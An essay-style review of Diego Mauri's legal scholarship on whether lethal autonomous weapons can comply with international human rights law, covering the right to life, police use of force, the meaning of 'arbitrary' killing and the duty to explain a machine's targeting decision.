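# Diego Mauri on autonomous weapons and international human rights law

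## Mauri's work and the legal question it addresses

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, so lawyers have to work out from older, more general rules whether a state may leave the decision to kill a person to a machine. Most of their writing is about war. Diego Mauri, an Italian international lawyer at the University of Palermo, is one of the few who have also examined the question at length under human rights law, the international law that governs how states treat individuals in peace and in war.

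Mauri earned a law degree in Milan in 2015 and defended a doctoral thesis at Palermo on 8 March 2019. The thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law* (2019), is the fullest open-access version of Mauri's argument. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Protection of the Human Person* (2022) reworks the thesis as a book. Mauri also received a shared prize from the Italian Society of International and European Union Law for a 2020 article on the Holy See's position on autonomous weapons. After some years of research in Florence, Mauri returned to Palermo in 2022 and, according to *Curriculum vitae di Diego Mauri* (2026), became associate professor there on 17 October 2025.

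Mauri's later articles cover related problems. *Chi uccide paga. Modelli di responsabilità internazionale dello Stato e armi autonome* (2023), whose title begins "Whoever kills pays", is about states' responsibility for what their autonomous weapons do. *Numeri, persone, umanità* (2024) is about software already in use that proposes targets to the Israeli army in its war against Hamas. The newest article, *Attacco armato non intenzionale e legittima difesa putativa al tempo dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), discusses when a state may use force against another state at all, which the thesis deliberately left aside. For example, an early-warning system might wrongly report an attack, and the state that owns it might strike back within seconds. Mauri argues that an armed attack, which gives rise to the right of self-defence, requires a hostile intention even where the force is very grave.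 On that view, a strike that no state intended would not be an armed attack.

Mauri has also taken part in the diplomacy. An earlier list of posts (Mauri, 2024) records work as a delegate of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in April 2016, November 2017 and August 2018. The Holy See calls for a ban, and Mauri was writing the thesis in those same years, so the role is relevant when weighing the thesis. However, the thesis does not simply repeat the delegation's case. It finds, for example, that killing by algorithm does not as such break the rules on weapons and targeting in war.

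Those talks have not led to a ban. Haski (2026), in *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l’umanità*, an opinion column that deplores the outcome, reports that states reached a compromise in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to spend two years trying to draft rules for autonomous weapons, without a total prohibition. More than a hundred countries had wanted to stop these weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a ban. So for now, the legal position still depends on general rules of the kind Mauri examines.

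### How an autonomous weapon chooses its target

The definition at the start of this section is close to one that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used almost the same words a year later. The definition excludes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has picked. A weapon whose operator can still call off an attack is included if it can select and strike targets without a human command.

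In the thesis, Mauri prefers to treat autonomy as a matter of degree and borrows a ten-level scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto. At level 7, the machine acts first and informs the human afterwards, and at level 10 it is fully autonomous. Mauri sees something new beginning at level 7, whereas the American definition already counts a weapon as autonomous if its operator has a few seconds to object. The difference matters because a state could cite a short veto as evidence that people remain in charge.

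Which functions a machine performs alone matters as well as how autonomous it is. A toaster and a landmine both work without human help, as one analyst whom Mauri cites observed, but only the landmine causes concern. The functions that concern Mauri are choosing a human target and attacking it. Mauri adds that a machine's autonomy is always conferred by people. The legal argument depends on this point, because if people decide how much autonomy to give a machine, the law can oblige them to withhold some of it.

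Mauri uses the term "algorithmic target construction" for the three-step process by which such a weapon would come to target a particular person. The term had appeared in a 2017 briefing by the Geneva Academy, a research institute for humanitarian law and human rights, and Mauri devoted an article to the subject in 2019.

The system first collects data, which may include faces and other bodily features, movements, information that reveals a person's ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and very large datasets that software can search for correlations. The weapon must screen everyone in an area to find its few targets, so it collects data on far more people than it attacks.

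Then algorithms process the data. Mauri expects many of them to be self-learning, meaning that they improve from examples instead of following only rules a programmer wrote. People may find it hard to understand how these algorithms work and therefore to predict their results.

The third step is the decision, which Mauri calls "categorical" in two senses. The machine does not choose freely, since its program determines the result, and it decides by putting people into categories. The second sense seems to matter more. A program that used random numbers would not be determined as strictly, but it would be no freer, and it would still sort people into categories and act on that basis.

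The model for this is the "signature strike", a practice that became more common under President Obama. The attackers select a person for a drone attack solely on the pattern of that person's behaviour, the "signature". They do not know who the person is, and may not find out afterwards. They can watch people closely for a long time. Mauri quotes the line "We even go to their funerals" from a 2012 article in *Der Spiegel* on American drone crews.

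In an invented example of these steps, a drone circles over a district for three weeks. Its sensors record that one man drives out before dawn with heavy sacks and stops at several houses, two of which belong to known fighters. The software finds that his routine closely matches those of people the army has earlier classed as arms couriers. It classifies him as a courier and the drone fires, although a baker delivering flour could have produced the same data.

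In a signature strike a person still gives the order, whereas an autonomous weapon would make that last decision as well. Mauri's analysis is about this difference. The human order may, however, be a weaker safeguard than it appears. People tend to accept what a computer proposes and discount evidence against it (automation bias), and Mauri notes that they defer more when the system is more reliable. With the Israeli systems, for example, operators could settle on a target in about 20 seconds, and the margin of error was around 10%, according to the press investigation Mauri draws on in the 2024 article. If those figures are right, about one proposed target in ten was a mistake, and operators had very little time to find out which one. Mauri concludes that the law of armed conflict does not forbid this type of system in itself, but that the actual systems are inconsistent with it.

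### Two bodies of law

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight, whether the war is between states or internal. It is based on the assumption that people will kill each other in war, and is meant to limit how they do so. Some of its rules prohibit kinds of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Other rules apply to each attack. The attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions. Within those limits, a soldier may generally attack an enemy soldier who poses no threat at that moment.

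Human rights law starts instead from each individual's claims against the state. Killing is an exception that the state must justify, and the person's own conduct matters far more than membership of a hostile group. Human rights law applies at all times, so in an armed conflict both bodies of law apply, and lawyers have to work out how they fit together.

The law of armed conflict, by contrast, applies only in an armed conflict. Police officers who arrest a robber or hold back a crowd are engaged in law enforcement, whatever weapons they carry. Law enforcement is the use of state power to keep order and stop crime outside the fighting of an armed conflict. Only human rights law governs what these officers do. The same drone with the same software would therefore be subject to different rules over a battlefield and over a demonstration.

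When a state kills a suspected terrorist abroad, it may claim to be at war while others see a police matter. In the thesis, Mauri expects autonomous weapons to appear wherever drones already operate, and he names crowd control, border monitoring and targeted killings abroad. He does not discuss how to classify the disputed cases, which is a reasonable limit for a thesis. But anyone who wants to apply the results to a particular strike has to settle first whether there was an armed conflict, and for targeted killings this is often disputed.

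### The right to life

The two most relevant treaties both protect life, but in different ways. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a worldwide treaty, states that "every human being has the inherent right to life", requires the law to protect that right, and adds, "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The article does not list permitted killings, so whether a killing violates it depends almost entirely on the meaning of "arbitrarily", which is broader than "in breach of domestic law".

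The European Convention on Human Rights is more specific. Article 2 forbids intentional killing, except to carry out a court's death sentence. It also permits force that results in death if the force is "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to lawfully put down a riot or insurrection.

Neither article specifies who or what must make the decision. The drafters, writing in the mid-twentieth century, had little reason to raise the point. A lawyer who believes the right to life requires a human decision must therefore derive that requirement from more general words, such as "arbitrarily", or look for it elsewhere in the law.

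In a public emergency, a state may suspend some of its human rights obligations, but not the right to life. The European Convention makes an exception only for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, wrote in 2018 that the right is not absolute, since the Covenant forbids only arbitrary killing. Mauri answers that the right is absolute as a whole, and that the conditions for a lawful killing are part of the right itself. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because both sides accept that some killings are lawful. But Mauri concludes from this view that courts must read those conditions narrowly, which would make it harder for a state to justify a new kind of killing under them.

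The right to life gives states a negative duty not to kill unlawfully and a positive duty to protect life. The positive duty covers what a state does before and after it uses force, including which weapons it gives its officers, how it trains them, and whether it investigates a death. A state could therefore violate the right to life through the way it buys and prepares an autonomous weapon, regardless of what the weapon does when it is used.

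### Whether machines can obey the rules, and whether they should decide

For each body of law, Mauri separately asks whether autonomous weapons can comply with the rules and, if they can, whether they should be the ones to decide.

The first question is how well autonomous weapons would perform. Critics doubt that software can tell a fighter from a civilian, or judge how much force a situation calls for. Supporters reply that machines do not panic or take revenge, and may come to comply with the law better than soldiers do. In his thesis, Mauri says the "days are numbered" for the critics' argument because it rests on technical defects, and engineers may well bring the machines up to an acceptable standard.

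For the second question, Mauri therefore assumes the supporters' best case, a weapon that follows every rule, and does so better than a human would, and asks whether anything is still wrong when it kills someone. Mauri's working hypothesis is that something may be, because a machine cannot understand the gravity of what it does, and a killing that no one has decided on with that understanding may be incompatible with human dignity and with the principle of humanity. Dignity is the worth every person has as a human being. The principle of humanity is the idea in the law of armed conflict that even an enemy is owed a minimum of humane treatment.

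If this second objection is a legal one, international law already forbids states to use these weapons against people, and a treaty banning them would only confirm that. If it is only a moral one, it is a reason to change the law, but a weapon that obeys all the rules remains lawful until states do so. Mauri is aware that many lawyers will find the argument too moral to count as law, and he spends much of the thesis trying to answer them.

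The thesis covers the law of armed conflict, then human rights law, and then meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep a real part in decisions to use force. The book (Mauri 2022) puts human rights law before the law of armed conflict and follows both with a chapter on the "accountability gap", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The new order does not by itself show that Mauri changed any conclusion, but it helps the reader. Only human rights law applies in a police operation, so the reader can consider what the right to life requires of a machine before taking up the wider permission to kill that applies in war.

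## The right to life when police use force

In the human rights chapter of his thesis, Mauri concentrates on police work, where the state has no wartime permission to kill. Besides the treaties, he relies on two UN texts, the 1979 Code of Conduct for police and the 1990 Basic Principles on the use of force and firearms. Neither is binding in itself, but courts and UN committees cite them so often that Mauri regards their main provisions on force as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

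Mauri takes from this material tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, and duties to choose weapons carefully and to train those who use them. For each test and duty, he asks whether a state breaks the rule simply because no human decides at the moment of the killing. He concludes that it does not, provided the machine performs at least as well as a human officer.

### Privacy and discrimination

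A weapon meant to find one suspect in a crowd has to scan the whole crowd. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that a Hungarian surveillance law against terrorism violated the right to privacy. A state may normally interfere with privacy where this is "necessary in a democratic society", but the Court required strict necessity because automated collection reaches so far. Mauri infers that the conditions become stricter as surveillance does more damage to people's rights, and that they must be far stricter still when the purpose is to find someone to shoot. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) goes further and treats mass surveillance as always unlawful, because it is neither necessary nor proportionate.

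Mauri also requires that the targeting software have no racial or other discriminatory bias, a standard that few human police forces would meet. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, considers the risk of discrimination high. He cites software that American courts use to estimate how dangerous defendants are, which the news organisation ProPublica found to be biased against Black people.

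Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, had suggested a more direct argument for a ban, which was that human rights law forbids inhuman treatment and force that a machine applies on its own might be "inhuman" by definition. Mauri calls this "at best far-fetched" as a statement of existing law, because courts have always looked at what happens to the victim, not at the nature of whoever inflicts the harm.

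### Legality

A killing by the police must have a basis in law that is detailed enough to guide the officers. In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), the European Court required national rules that protect people against arbitrariness, abuse of force and even avoidable accidents. Mauri thinks a state can meet this test for autonomous weapons by adopting proper rules for them, and he treats whether a human takes the decision as a separate matter.

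International guidance so far favours leaving life and death decisions to humans. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI says that, as a rule, people should not cede such decisions to AI systems. A 2023 toolkit by INTERPOL and a UN crime research institute advises police forces against using systems that act without human supervision. *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes Beirão and Wouters, 2024) points out that neither text is binding, and that rules on autonomous weapons made within the law of armed conflict, the framework of the Geneva talks, would not apply to the police. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers both war and policing, and counts at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a binding treaty on these weapons.

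### Necessity and the barricaded suspect

Police may use lethal force only as a last resort and for a legitimate purpose. They must try persuasion first, then less dangerous weapons, and they must arrest a suspect if they reasonably can. Mauri cites *Shchiborshch and Kuzmina v. Russia* (2014), in which the European Court apparently suggested that officers should wait for suitable resources to arrive before using lethal force. There may be no time for these steps if someone is about to set off a bomb.

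The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta objects that machines have "no capacity to read the intention of suspects" and so cannot tell when force is necessary. Mauri replies that this is an objection to the technology, and that a machine that could read intentions could pass the necessity test.

He then imagines a suspect who has barricaded himself in a compound and is shooting at any bystander he can see. The police send an autonomous weapon. According to Mauri, it would have to approach, order the man to surrender and, if he refuses, stop him from threatening anyone else. The offer of surrender is compulsory where there is time, because a man who gives himself up is no longer a threat and the police can arrest him. The machine must therefore be able to recognise a surrender. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers this hard, since the machine would have to perceive what the person is doing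 and understand the context well enough to tell a real surrender from a fake one. A simple version may already exist in the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that, according to Spagnolo, can issue spoken warnings and recognise when an intruder drops a weapon and raises both hands. A frightened man behind a window is a harder case, because he may not know how to behave towards a machine, and Human Rights Watch warns that it could mistake his fear for a threat.

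A police officer under fire may shoot to save his own life. Since a robot has no life to save, one could argue that it should let the suspect shoot at it first, or carry only less-lethal weapons, such as tasers. Mauri agrees that this would make it easier to respect the rule of necessity, but he expects states to let such expensive machines fire back when they are about to be destroyed. It is hard to see how that could be lawful, because Article 2 of the European Convention permits lethal force in defence of a "person", which a robot is not. In Mauri's example, the danger to bystanders could justify killing the man, but most of that justification is gone if the police can clear the street so that he can hit nothing except the robot. Maya Brehm (2017) argues more generally in *Defending the Boundary* that a system that removes the danger to officers also removes a key justification for deadly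 force.

The machine might still be allowed to carry a gun in some cases. If the suspect were out of taser range and took aim at a neighbour running across the road, a human officer with a rifle could lawfully shoot the suspect. Mauri also notes that less-lethal weapons sometimes kill. According to Common Dreams (2014), Heyns warned the UN General Assembly that police may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to assess whether the force is excessive.

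The closest real case took place in Dallas in July 2016. The police had cornered a gunman in a college building after he shot several people at a demonstration. When negotiations broke down, they killed him with an explosive charge carried by a bomb disposal robot. Officers steered the robot remotely and the police chief had authorised the plan, so the case is little help in understanding autonomy, as Spagnolo acknowledges, but it is more useful on necessity. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued that the police had no immediate need to kill the man, though the police chief gave a different account. If O'Connell is right, the killing was unlawful even though people made every decision. This supports Mauri's view that whether a killing is necessary and whether a human decided on it are separate questions.

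### Proportionality and honest belief

Even when the police cannot avoid using force, they may not use more than the threat justifies. In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who endangers nobody, even if he will otherwise escape. Mauri thinks the law is moving towards the principle that only protecting life can justify a deliberate killing.

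Officers often have to judge a threat in seconds, and they make mistakes. The Court assesses such mistakes by the standard of "honest belief", which comes from *McCann v. the United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot three IRA members whom they believed to be about to set off a bomb by remote control. The Court held that a killing can be justified if it rests on an honest belief held for good reasons at the time, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. It therefore accepted the soldiers' actions, but found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life because the authorities had controlled and organised the operation without enough care. *Armani da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) concerned a Brazilian man whom London police killed because they took him for a suicide bomber. The Court confirmed that judges must consider whether the belief was reasonable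 from the position of the person who used the force.

A machine has no beliefs, so Mauri suggests it may be enough instead that the system worked in a way that would appear reasonable to a human afterwards. An investigator would check the data the machine recorded, assess how the system performed, and compare this with what a human officer would have done in the same situation. If the officer would have acted in the same way, the force was proportionate.

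The Court asks what a particular officer believed, whereas Mauri asks what an imaginary officer would have done. Lawyers often use imaginary reasonable people, so the change is not absurd. But the Court was lenient in *McCann* partly because a stricter rule would burden officers unrealistically and perhaps endanger their lives or other people's. The concern for officers no longer applies when the shooter is a machine. Yet if a machine had killed the man in London after the same misidentification, Mauri's comparison would apparently excuse the killing as long as officers would have made the same mistake.

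The honest belief of someone else, such as the commander who sent the machine, would be a poor substitute, because it would be about the machine's reliability rather than the man it killed, whom the commander may never have heard of. *McCann* itself seems to offer a better solution. If nobody at the scene held a belief that could excuse the killing, the state would have to defend how it planned and controlled the operation, and the United Kingdom lost *McCann* on that ground.

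### The choice of weapon

The duty of precaution requires the authorities to plan an operation, including the choice of weapon, so as to reduce the risk to life. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), Russian jets dropped heavy bombs on the village of Katyr-Yurt in Chechnya. The Court accepted that the operation had a legitimate aim but found that Russia had not taken the necessary care for the villagers' lives. *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011) was about the gas that Russian forces used to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre. More than a hundred hostages died, but the Court did not find the gas disproportionate, because it was not supposed to kill and left the hostages a high chance of survival.

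Mauri argues that an autonomous weapon is not indiscriminate in the way a large bomb is. It can carry various weapons, including less-lethal ones. If it can stop a terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb, and do so without hurting bystanders, the state's choice to use it is lawful.

Brehm discusses cases that are closer to automated killing. *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) concerned people who died trying to escape from East Germany, whose border had mines and automatic-fire devices. The Court condemned the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of these weapons and the "categorical" orders to the guards to protect the border at all costs. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), a boy lost a leg after following his sheep into a minefield around a security post. The Court held that the fence and warning signs were clearly insufficient. Brehm concludes that if anyone who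 enters an area could set off a weapon, the state must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. The weapon Mauri has in mind would be far more selective than a mine. But if it sometimes mistakes a shepherd for a gunman, the state has the same problem on a smaller scale, and in a city the police can seldom keep people away.

### Training, and whether the machine is a weapon or an officer

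The *Nachova* judgment also dealt with training. Officers must learn to judge whether firearms are absolutely necessary, guided by the fundamental value of human life as well as the letter of the regulations. Mauri thinks a machine that decides when to use lethal force counts as a law enforcement official, so this duty applies to it in an adapted form, with programming in place of education. He concedes that no algorithm can understand the value of a life, and compares this to a spam filter, which sorts messages well without understanding them. Since the purpose of training is better conduct, he thinks supporters of these weapons can argue that such understanding is unnecessary if the software limits force as reliably as good training would.

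However, Mauri has just treated the same machine as a weapon that the state must choose with care. If it is a weapon, some official uses it, and that official must be trained and must judge whether force is necessary. That comes close to requiring a human decision after all. If the machine is itself the official, it should meet the standard for officials, which the Court deliberately set higher than obedience to written rules. Mauri's argument seems to depend on both descriptions. Gomes Beirão and Wouters apply the duty to the people who supervise the weapon, who must learn not to approve its proposals automatically. This is simpler, but it does not cover a machine that nobody supervises.

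A Turkish study, Akkuş (2022), in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, rejects the idea that such a machine could be a combatant in war, because its makers and users could then blame the machine. When discussing police training, however, it treats the machine as an official, as Mauri does. Critics of autonomous weapons might cite the study because its abstract states that these weapons cannot comply with the right to life, but its conclusion states that existing case law does not suggest this. Much of its wording closely parallels Mauri's thesis, which is not in its list of references, so the study should not count as independent support for either side.

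### Whether equal performance is enough

All of these findings depend on the premise that if a human officer may lawfully act in a certain way, and a machine performs as well as that officer, a death the machine causes may also be lawful. Mauri writes that this premise "seems to be undisputed", which is too strong.

One problem is that performance is measured as an average, while the law judges each killing separately. Suppose a city's officers wrongly shoot two of every hundred armed suspects they confront, and a machine does the same. The equal rates don't show whether any particular death was lawful. Mauri's comparison with a human officer avoids this problem because the investigator looks at the individual case. A good test record would therefore help to justify buying the machine, but it could not excuse a particular killing.

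Many of the critics' doubts are about what machines can do. Spagnolo wrote in 2017 that it was reasonable to doubt whether robots could "at present" assess necessity and proportionality. Gomes Beirão and Wouters still had such doubts in 2024, and argue that states should refrain from using fully autonomous weapons while they persist. Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that a machine will ever interpret people as accurately as a human does, partly because machines have no emotions. This is a prediction about technology that better machines could prove wrong. Mauri expected in 2019 that the necessary situational awareness might take years or even decades to develop. In the meantime the doubts have some legal weight, because the UN Human Rights Committee wrote in 2018 that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or in peace, without first establishing that their use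 conforms with the right to life.

Brehm raises an objection that is harder to answer with better engineering. Under human rights law, lethal force must be justified by the concrete circumstances of the person about to be shot, which Brehm calls the duty to "individuate" the use of force. Under cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, the authorities must assess whether lethal force is absolutely necessary even if someone ignores a warning, seems to have a weapon or wears an enemy uniform. Brehm argues that an autonomous weapon fits the person into a process that others determined beforehand, rather than considering him in real time. Brehm therefore concludes that a human must be actively engaged every time the police use force. Mauri accepts this duty in a footnote, but he does not accept that it requires a human each time.

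Mauri could reply that software which detects this man raising this rifle is responding to concrete circumstances, and that police officers also apply criteria they learned in advance. The important difference is probably that an officer can notice when the criteria do not fit the case. If software could do that too, part of Brehm's objection would depend on the state of the technology after all. But Mauri makes his position harder to defend by calling the machine's decisions "categorical", the word the Court used against the East German orders. Those orders were given to human guards, so the Court's reasoning applies to rigid rules whether people or machines follow them, and it leaves open whether a more flexible machine would be lawful.

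Brehm leaves open a possible exception for a hostage-taker who might be visible too briefly for a human sniper to shoot, for only a fraction of a second. A machine could then choose the moment to fire. But people would have chosen the target and would be supervising the machine throughout, so humans would still have decided to kill this particular man.

Heyns (2017) argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out fully autonomous weapons, even if human rights might seem to support their use. No technical improvement could overcome this objection. But it needs a legal basis other than the rules on police use of force, because on Mauri's reading none of those rules specifies who must decide whether to use force.

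## Arbitrary killing and the duty to explain a machine's decision

The rules on police force do not specify who must decide on a killing. A lawyer who hopes to find a ban on autonomous weapons in the existing right to life therefore has to rely on the word "arbitrarily" in Article 6 of the Covenant. Heyns did so in his 2013 report to the UN. On this argument, non-human decisions to use lethal force are "inherently arbitrary, and all resulting deaths are arbitrary deprivations of life". Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued similarly that without human control, supervision and responsibility there is "no way to guarantee that the use of force is not arbitrary".

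Step by step, the argument is this:

1. A state may not take anyone's life arbitrarily.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human being decided on it.
3. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, no human being has decided on that killing.
4. Every killing by an autonomous weapon is therefore arbitrary, however well the machine performs.

The treaty prohibits arbitrary killing, and autonomous weapons, more or less by definition, kill without a human decision. The claim that needs proof is that a killing is arbitrary simply because no human decided on it. Asaro's wording supports a weaker claim. If nobody can guarantee that a machine will never use force arbitrarily, it may be that only some of its killings are arbitrary, and nobody can give that guarantee for police officers either. Heyns's claim covers every killing by such a weapon, so it depends on what "arbitrary" means.

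### The meaning of "arbitrary"

Governments disagreed about the meaning of "arbitrary" from the start. When they drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s, some delegates took it to mean illegal, while others took it to mean unjust, even where domestic law allowed the act. The dispute returned during the drafting of Article 6. Some delegations, including the United States and the Soviet Union, preferred a general limit, and others wanted a detailed list of permitted killings. The death penalty made agreement especially hard. Mauri cites the human rights lawyer Kevin Boyle, according to whom the drafters accepted the sentence with "arbitrarily" in it "very much as a last resort". Mauri infers that the word stands in for exceptions the delegates could not agree to list.

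Later decisions ruled out the narrower meaning. In a 1982 case against Colombia, the UN Human Rights Committee found a killing by state agents arbitrary although Colombian law justified it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also counts unjust killings as arbitrary, but judges injustice by necessity and proportionality. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights considers a killing arbitrary if it results from a breach of the treaty's procedural or substantive safeguards, and Mauri adds that the term means nothing more ("nihil pluris").

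The UN Human Rights Committee gives the fullest list of signs that a killing is arbitrary in its *General comment No. 36* (2019) on Article 6. The signs are inappropriateness, injustice, lack of predictability and lack of due process, and the Committee also asks whether the killing was reasonable, necessary and proportionate. (The list is in paragraph 12 of the adopted text. The thesis cites paragraph 18, probably from a draft.) None of these elements concerns who makes the decision, so Mauri concludes that Heyns and Asaro's claim is at most proposed law.

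This seems right as an account of what courts and committees have decided, but it is less conclusive about what "arbitrary" could mean. "Injustice" and "inappropriateness" are broad terms, and Human Rights Watch points out that the negotiators gave "arbitrary" an ethical meaning as well as a legal one. Someone who believes it is unjust to die by a machine's decision can therefore argue from the Committee's own list, but still has to explain why it is unjust. Heyns's explanation is human dignity, which is a separate argument.

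In paragraph 65, the Committee sets a condition for autonomous weapons, that states should first establish that their use conforms with the right to life. It adds that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. The condition supports Mauri's position, because if every killing by such a weapon were arbitrary, no such weapon could meet it and the Committee would have had no reason to state it.

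In 2020, after Mauri had defended the thesis, the Committee took a stricter position on demonstrations. In General Comment No. 37, on the right of peaceful assembly, it stated that fully autonomous weapons that could kill participants without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". It made no exception for machines that perform well. Such comments do not bind states, and this one interprets a different article, so it does not prove that machine killing is arbitrary in general. But for demonstrations, at least, the body that monitors the Covenant now rejects Mauri's view that good performance could be enough.

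Human Rights Watch reaches Heyns's conclusion by a different argument. It holds that killings by autonomous weapons would be arbitrary because the machines could not judge necessity and proportionality, or talk a suspect into giving up before resorting to lethal force. These are predictions about how well the machines will perform. The organisation makes a separate objection, based partly on dignity, that would remain even if the technology overcame these difficulties. Its understanding of "arbitrary" is therefore closer to Mauri's than its call for a ban suggests, and the two disagree mainly about what machines will be able to do.

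### Why each killing must be explainable

Mauri reads the ban on arbitrary killing as a requirement that people be able to explain and understand each decision to use lethal force, or more exactly the algorithmic process that led to it. Heyns, by contrast, requires that a human make the decision. Mauri's reasoning is that an unreasonable killing is arbitrary, and nobody can judge whether a killing was reasonable without learning why it happened. Investigators can question a police officer who shoots someone, but when a machine shoots, the explanation has to come from the system. If self-learning software shoots a man because it classified him as a bomber, and nobody can find out how it arrived at that result, then the operator, the prosecutor, the judge and the public cannot assess whether the killing was reasonable.

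Mauri also goes too far in making the converse claim that as long as people can verify and explain how and why the machine acted, the killing "could not be deemed arbitrary". Suppose the drone in the earlier example fires at the baker, and its records show that it did so because he left before dawn with heavy sacks and stopped at two suspect houses. The explanation is complete, but the grounds for killing him were poor. An explanation allows people to test whether a killing was necessary and proportionate, but it cannot replace those tests. Since the thesis spends many pages on them, explainability is best read as an additional condition.

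Very simple machines would meet this condition. Mauri's *'Killer Pays'* (2024) lists weapons that already operate autonomously without AI, such as the Phalanx gun, which defends American ships against missiles. A gun that fired at anyone who crossed a line would be fully explainable, as were the automatic-fire devices on the East German border, which the European Court condemned. The requirement is therefore useful against sophisticated weapons whose decisions nobody can explain, but other rules are needed to stop the crudest ones.

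Mauri derives the same requirement from the duty to investigate deaths, which is one of the state's positive duties under the right to life. After a killing by its agents, the state must hold a prompt, thorough and independent inquiry that can establish whether the force was lawful and who was responsible. The family must have access to the inquiry, and it must allow some public scrutiny. In *Isayeva v. Russia*, the case about the bombed village, the European Court also found the investigation ineffective because the authorities had made "few attempts to find an explanation" for serious and credible allegations.

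The Court treats the duty to investigate as one of means, so a state can fulfil it without finding the culprit. A state might therefore argue that its investigators did everything they could and that nobody could have understood the software. The likely answer is that the state chose the software, and a state that buys a weapon whose decisions no inquiry can reconstruct has made an effective inquiry impossible before anyone is killed.

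Machines could also make investigations better, since police officers misremember shootings and some lie about them. Mauri mentions a "black box" that would record the weapon's data and let an operator trace why it acted as it did. (Engineers also use the term for the opposite, a system whose workings nobody can see, and Human Rights Watch uses it in that sense.) Mauri concludes that the duty to investigate does not require a human to be present at the killing, as long as people can afterwards trace how and why the machine acted and can assign responsibility if the killing was unlawful.

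### Legibility and automated decisions

To work out what kind of explanation a state would owe, Mauri turns to data protection law, which already covers software that makes decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, Convention 108, gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them. Both texts also give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

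Scholars disagree about how much these provisions guarantee. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Regulation contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions, and that because of the word "solely", even nominal human involvement may take a decision outside the rule. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé answered later that year that the Regulation's provisions together create a "right to legibility", which lets people find out how a system works in general and why it reached a particular decision about them. They also argued that nominal human involvement does not remove this protection.

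Their disagreement would matter a great deal for weapons. According to press reports on the Israeli targeting software, an operator could approve a target in about 20 seconds. Such a decision might still count as automated if Malgieri and Comandé are right, but probably not on Wachter's reading. The EU's Court of Justice has since moved towards Malgieri and Comandé on explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, it held that a person may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to reach its result.

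Mauri uses legibility mainly to test whether a state respects the right to life, both before and after a killing. He does not claim that the EU Regulation or Convention 108 governs autonomous weapons. The Regulation excludes police work against crime and the common foreign and security policy. Convention 108 covers public authorities more fully, and Mauri thinks it can also be used to protect life because its stated purpose is to protect human rights, "in particular" privacy.

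Before any killing, the state must publish understandable rules on when its machines may use lethal force. The European Court held in *Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011) that a legal framework must define the limited circumstances in which officers may shoot, and a framework that nobody can understand is unlikely to do that. This part of legibility also helps with the "lack of predictability" on the Committee's list, which an explanation after the killing cannot remedy. After a killing, the authorities must explain intelligibly how the process led to that person's death. If they cannot, Mauri argues, the state may be responsible for violating human rights law.

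Mauri finds that the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision does not already ban autonomous weapons outright. The argument for a ban is that these weapons often act in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for a human to intervene. If the law protects people from an automated refusal of credit, it should surely protect them from an automated killing. Mauri finds this reasoning appealing but warns that lending and police shootings are too different for such a quick comparison. The right also has exceptions, because a state may allow automated decisions if a law authorises them and provides adequate safeguards. Mauri assumes that a state would regulate its autonomous weapons by law and make them take account of the particular person's situation, so the exception could apply.

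Mauri seems to accept the exception too readily. The usual safeguards in the EU Regulation let people state their point of view, have a human review the decision and contest it. Someone refused a loan can use all of these, but someone who has been shot cannot. A critic could fairly argue that no safeguard is adequate for an irreversible decision. That argument would still be an analogy with a law written for other purposes, and Mauri is right that an analogy is not enough to establish a prohibition.

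### How far learned systems can be explained

Mauri's condition could be easy or almost impossible to satisfy, depending on the technology. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that it was not possible to examine and document how deep learning systems reach their decisions. Most modern image recognition uses deep learning. If Human Rights Watch is right, Mauri's condition already excludes any weapon that relies on deep learning to choose its targets.

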